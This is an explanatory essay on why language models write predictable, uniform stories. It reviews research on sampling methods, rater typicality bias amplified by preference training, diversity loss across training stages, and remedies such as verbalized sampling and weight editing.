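The word "lighthouse" was hundreds of times more common in the generated stories than in novels or the web fiction that Hamilton and Mimno searched. This is evidence against the common explanation that a language model writes the average of its training data. The program draws each token at random and does not blend texts together. If the probabilities matched the training data and the draw were fair, a subject that people seldom write about would seldom come up. For it to appear in every second story, something has to make likely choices likelier than they were in the data. Developers can do this when they choose how the program draws words, and again when they train the model on examples and ratings.

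### Choosing the likeliest words

The most direct way to get predictable text is to search for the most probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a large version of GPT-2, a base model, which continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. One method was beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and looks for the most probable one overall. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. Such loops persist because each time a phrase is repeated, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

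Drawing words at random from the model's full probabilities failed in the opposite way, by making the text incoherent. The unicorns became cattle that say "Lunch, marge". GPT-2 gave tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens a tiny probability each, but these added up, so it picked unsuitable tokens too often. Each odd word then became part of the text the model had to continue.

Researchers therefore exclude the unlikely words. **Top-k sampling** keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. **Nucleus sampling**, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, so the set is larger when more words would fit. In the earlier example, where the house at the end of the lane was "empty" (50%), "quiet" (30%) or "yellow" (20%), a total of 80% excludes "yellow" and raises the probabilities of "empty" and "quiet" to 62.5% and 37.5%.

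The table compares these methods by perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 12 equally likely options. HUSE is Hashimoto and colleagues' combined score for quality and variety, where 1 is best.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
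| People | 12.4 | 0.3% | – |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.5 | 28.9% | – |
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| Full probabilities | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |

(Cutting off words outright would push HUSE close to 0, so for those two methods the researchers mixed in 10% of the original probabilities.)

These figures mean that the model typically gave the next word a probability of about 8% in human text and about 68% in beam-search text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people who want to communicate avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher H. P. Grice observed, so a good writer repeatedly departs from the most predictable wording.

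That may be true of writers, but it isn't needed to explain the gap. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it will almost certainly never occur, because an ordinary or average run has about 40 tails. The most likely text is similarly unlike both ordinary and average text, whether or not writers intend the difference.

### Why raters rewarded caution

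In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowd workers rate 100 GPT-2 passages of varying probability on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a decline the researchers called the "likelihood trap". If the passages were 30 tokens long, as in the main experiment, the turning point corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. Very improbable passages were often nonsense, and the most probable ones often just repeated their opening.

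Fewer than 0.5% of the passages drawn from the model's full probabilities were likely enough to fall into the trap, so over most of the range, raters preferred more probable text. In the main experiment, with more than 38,000 paired ratings, raters also tended to prefer output from settings that reduced variety. A developer who tuned a system by its ratings would have had good reason to choose those settings.

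The researchers proposed judging a system by its quality plus λ times its diversity, where λ is how much diversity matters for the task. Their example is a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything. Each reply is reasonable, but the chatbot is dull to talk to. Rating replies one at a time ignores diversity, which in effect sets λ to zero.

Cautious sampling also made machine text harder for people to recognise. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested university students who had first gone through ten examples together. On passages of 192 tokens, the students' accuracy was 64% for top-k text, 71% for text drawn from the full probabilities and 77% for nucleus text. There were only about 80 judgements of each kind of machine text, so the gap between 64% and 71% could be chance, though the gap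 between 64% and 77% probably isn't.

A classifier trained on labelled examples was best at detecting top-k text, which people found hardest to detect. It was right 88% of the time about top-k text, 81% about nucleus text and 79% about text from the full probabilities. Top-k sampling removes the odd words that people notice but uses common words too often. A program can detect this by counting words, which readers don't do. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of top-k choices, whereas in human text it took at least 1,100 different tokens to reach that share.

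However, the classifier did badly on text sampled differently from its training text. After training on top-k text, it was right about such text 90% of the time, but when the machine text was sampled from the full probabilities, it was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

These experiments explain part of the GPT-3 result, since Clark's team also sampled cautiously, at a temperature of 0.7. Cautious sampling can increase the sameness of current chatbots, but it doesn't create it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that assistants' story completions and other open-ended answers remained alike even at high temperatures, so the narrowing must already be in the probabilities the program samples from.

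### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Jiayi Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, which is also how Porter and Machery explained readers' preference for machine poems. If raters favour the more familiar of two equally good answers, they have a typicality bias, and preference training can turn a slight bias in the raters into a strong one in the model.

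The derivation starts by splitting the reward for an answer *y* into two parts:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the base model writes *y*, used as a proxy for how familiar the answer is. The number α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters respond only to quality.

Preference training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times a measure of the distance between the two, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without it, the best model would be one that always gave the answer with the highest reward. With it, a known result gives the ideal compromise, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

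new probability of y ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

The next step is to put the two-part reward into this formula. The familiarity part becomes exp(α log p(y) / β), which is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the p(y) already there gives:

new probability of y ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers the quality factor is the same, so it cancels, and their probabilities are proportional to p(y)^γ.

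Suppose that a base model, asked for a story, sets it in a lighthouse 50% of the time, a bakery 30% and a bus depot 20%, and that the three stories are equally good. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.1, so that γ is 6. Raising the shares to the sixth power gives 0.0156, 0.0007 and 0.00006, which rescale to about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. A slight preference among raters for the familiar setting is enough to cause this shift, even if none of them dislikes bus depots, because training applies that preference to a model that already favours lighthouses.

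This is the same calculation as lowering the temperature to one-sixth, but it applies to whole answers, and training builds it into the model. If α were zero, γ would be 1 and the shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. In this idealised account, preference training removes bad answers but changes the mix of good ones only if raters have a bias.

Training can amplify any taste that raters share, not only a taste for familiarity. Suppose raters gave stories with hopeful endings a bonus of 0.2, regardless of quality. With β at 0.1, the odds of a hopeful ending against an equally good sad one would rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The derivation therefore shows how mild agreement among raters could produce uniform prose, but not which of their tastes did.

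### Estimating the bias

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores and used two large base models to calculate how probable each answer was. Raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When an answer went from one standard deviation less probable than the other answer to one standard deviation more probable, its chance of being judged more helpful rose from about 41% to 59%.

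However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and clear prose is often predictable. The researchers adjusted only for correctness, and not for other factors such as length, which strongly affected votes on LMArena. Some of the preference they measured for typical text may therefore be a preference for clarity or for longer answers. HelpSteer's ratings also measure helpfulness, so they are weak evidence of what raters want from a short story.

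The estimate of α also cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 for the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, γ would be 1.03, far below 6.

Even a γ of 1.03 can have a large effect, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. Suppose two equally good answers of 200 tokens differ by 0.5 in average log-probability, so that each token of the more familiar one is typically about 1.6 times as likely. The bias then multiplies the more familiar answer's odds by about 17. The mechanism still works with the measured bias, but the fall from 20% to 0.4% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

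The researchers also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. The researchers present this as evidence about human raters, but GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four datasets, and another combined several kinds of judgement. Most of these datasets had no separate scores for correctness, so the preferred answers may also have been more probable because they were better.

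GPT-4's choices still matter, since developers often use models as raters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges favoured text that was easy for them to predict, regardless of who wrote it. But the paper itself found that post-training made models' writing more predictable while barely increasing their preference for predictable writing as judges.

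### Variety after each stage of training

If biased ratings were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, checked this with OLMo 3, whose developer releases a copy of the model after every training stage. They compared three 7-billion-parameter versions built from the same base model. "Think" learned to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" went straight to reinforcement learning.

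The researchers generated 16 answers to each request in 15 kinds of task, from summaries to stories, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues similarly measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, a family of models trained from Llama 3.1. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each training stage.

| Model | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
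|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |
| Tulu 3 (poems only) | 46% | 24% | no exact figure |

In all three models that learned from example answers, training on those answers removed more variety than any other stage, and it came before preference training. In Tulu 3, it accounted for about 70% of the variety lost by the end of the first two stages. Preference training then removed roughly half of the remaining variety in Tulu 3 and more than a third in Instruct, so ratings seem to contribute to the loss, but they can't be its only cause or the first.

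Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the sources of the training examples explain the difference. Two other models wrote the answers that Think learned from, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's training began from Think, at the point where 38% of the variety was left, and training on its broader examples raised that to 62%. Think's examples also included long passages of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, but it does show that further training can restore some variety.

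Biased ratings may still have had an indirect influence. Chatbots that had already been through post-training wrote many of these example answers, and a model trained to copy the answers can pick up the chatbots' habits without any new ratings. This would also help explain why models from different companies use so many of the same names and settings, though nobody has traced a habit from one company's model to another's.

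Other researchers have found a different order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues think the data explain such disagreements, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left.

### Better stories, fewer kinds

Stories lost much of their variety. The 16 stories that the OLMo 3 base model wrote from Reddit prompts amounted to about 6.9 distinct kinds, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 16 (nothing in common). After post-training, both Think and Instruct scored about 2.6.

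Think's stories on these prompts became more alike in meaning, even though its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A reader who looked only at the wording would have thought the model had become more inventive.

Individually, the new stories were probably better than the base model's. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model acting as judge, preferred them in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, roughly what an unchanged model would win. A model judge may also favor predictable text, so the 97% figure could exaggerate the improvement. Even so, a developer choosing between these models for a chatbot would be unlikely to choose the base model.

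Some of the lost variety also consisted of mistakes. A base model often wanders off or fails to do what the request asks, and 16 different failures look varied. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained. Stories have no correct answer to check against, so the researchers couldn't separate out the mistakes in them.

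Developers want less variety in factual answers. Dhingra argues that whether variety is good depends on the purpose of the task, and gives the example of asking for the capital of France, where any departure from the usual answer is an error. A request for a story has no single correct answer. But the same model usually has to handle both kinds of request, and Karouzos and colleagues found that models that produced little variety on one task tended to produce little on the others.

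### Prompts, templates and the missing author

Part of the sameness comes from bare prompts such as "Write a story". Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that attributed differences in originality more to the prompts than to the models.

Chatbot software also wraps each request in a template the user doesn't see, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun and colleagues found that these markers substantially restrict the range of answers. A plausible reason is that the markers always came just before assistant-style answers in post-training, so they became a cue for them. Templates alone can't explain why the narrowing differs so much between training stages.

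A more literary explanation is that machine prose is generic because the model has no experience to draw on and nothing it needs to tell anyone. Grice's observation gives this some support, since a writer with a reader in mind has a reason to leave out the obvious. The deckhand mentioned Dougie's badly tied boat because he had seen it and it had annoyed him before.

However, lack of experience can't explain the sameness, because models that all lack it still write differently. A base model has no more experience than the chatbot made from it, yet the base model's stories were far more varied. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author's books also made its prose more distinctive without giving it any experience of life.

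It may better explain what the varied stories lack. Random sampling can produce an unlikely detail, but it doesn't provide a reason for that detail to be there. The base model's stories lost nearly every comparison despite their variety. A writer with something to say can write a sentence that is both improbable and apt, but methods that only flatten the probabilities have no obvious way to choose the improbable sentences that are apt.

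### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the request. The user asks for, say, five answers with a probability for each. If post-training has made the lighthouse story by far the most likely one, asking for a story again will mostly produce another lighthouse. But the most likely reply to a request for five stories with probabilities is a list, which can also include the story about the bus depot. Asking for answers with a probability below some threshold increased the variety further.

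The method depends on a model describing a range of answers better than it samples from them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this weakness in sampling and traces it to post-training. When Jiayi Zhang's team directly asked for the name of an American state, they kept getting California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet listed all the states with probabilities, those probabilities were close to how often each name appeared in a large collection of web text.

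The team asked a model to continue a story that opened "Without a goodbye". When it was prompted directly, all three of its attempts had a woman called Elara vanish and leave her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories featured a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables. The researchers chose these examples, but they also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

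| | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for several answers gave more than 90% of the benefit. For stories it gave almost none, and the probabilities seem to have made the difference. The paper's claim that the method improves "human evaluation scores by 25.7%" matches the row for poems. That figure measures how different the poems were, since people did not rate their quality. A Claude model rated quality and generally found it comparable, although the basic method lowered it somewhat in smaller models.

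*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of them when asked for up to 50 answers, 84% when also asked for probabilities, and 69% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Listing valid answers is a different task from writing varied stories, so this result and the earlier one can both be right. Together they suggest that much of the gain in variety comes from asking for many answers, and that asking for probabilities helps with some tasks and not others.

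The method also keeps no record of earlier conversations, so a thousand users could each receive a list with the same five ideas. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore added their running count of names. Asking for several sets of names with probabilities cut repetition by 89% on average, and adding the count raised the reduction to 95%.

### Raising the temperature

The typicality bias acts like a lower temperature, so raising the temperature would reverse it, but would also weaken the quality factor, which the training had sharpened at the same time. In the worked example, a temperature of 6 would cancel a γ of 6 and restore the shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

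Suppose a base model writes sound and flawed stories equally often, and the flawed ones score 0.5 lower for quality. With β at 0.1, the trained model writes about one flawed story for every 150 sound ones. At a temperature of 6, it would write about 43 for every 100. The higher temperature brings back the bus depot, but it also brings back flawed stories that training had rightly removed.

Real temperature sampling is cruder than this because it acts on one token at a time. Hugh Zhang and colleagues proved that changing the temperature token by token can't always reproduce the effect of changing it for whole texts. A high temperature mostly adds unexpected words, whereas the story needed a different setting or plot. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research by Peeperkorn and colleagues which found that temperature is only weakly related to how novel people or models judge a text to be, and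 more strongly related to incoherence.

Small increases in temperature can still help when combined with other methods. Jiayi Zhang's team tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Across this range, verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than direct requests did, and adjusting the temperature improved the balance further.

### Changing the model

Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can change the probabilities themselves. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) ran models on contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They scored each weight's contribution under each kind of instruction, then enlarged the weights that ranked highly only under the creative ones. This requires no further training and no examples of creative writing.

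The researchers tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on two tasks: finding unusual uses for everyday objects and inventing challenges for a game show. People rated the altered models' unusual uses as more original (average Cohen's d of 0.36) and more surprising (0.43), but less useful. One altered model suggested hollowing out a book, gluing in strips of wood and playing it as a marimba, which raters found very surprising but not very practical.

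The study had 720 raters, but half of them assessed a rival method, and only 30 raters judged each comparison. The answers were also short, such as a one-sentence idea for a marimba made from a book. A story has to remain coherent after its surprising premise, so the result doesn't show that altered weights would improve fiction.

Developers can also change the training. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example answers from many different models instead of one or two. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a method by Lanchantin and colleagues that selects answers for preference training by rarity as well as quality, so that training no longer always rewards the familiar answer. Paech and colleagues' method trains a model to avoid its most overused words and phrases. It suppressed about 90% of them while reducing quality by less than 1%, although removing a phrase doesn't change the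 plot it appeared in.

More variety isn't always better. As its title indicates, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too wide and too narrow a spread of answers as faults. A developer who wants a model to vary as much as people do needs a collection of human answers to compare it with. For fiction, the developer has to decide whose stories to use, and a model fitted to amateur stories from Reddit would vary differently from one fitted to an anthology.
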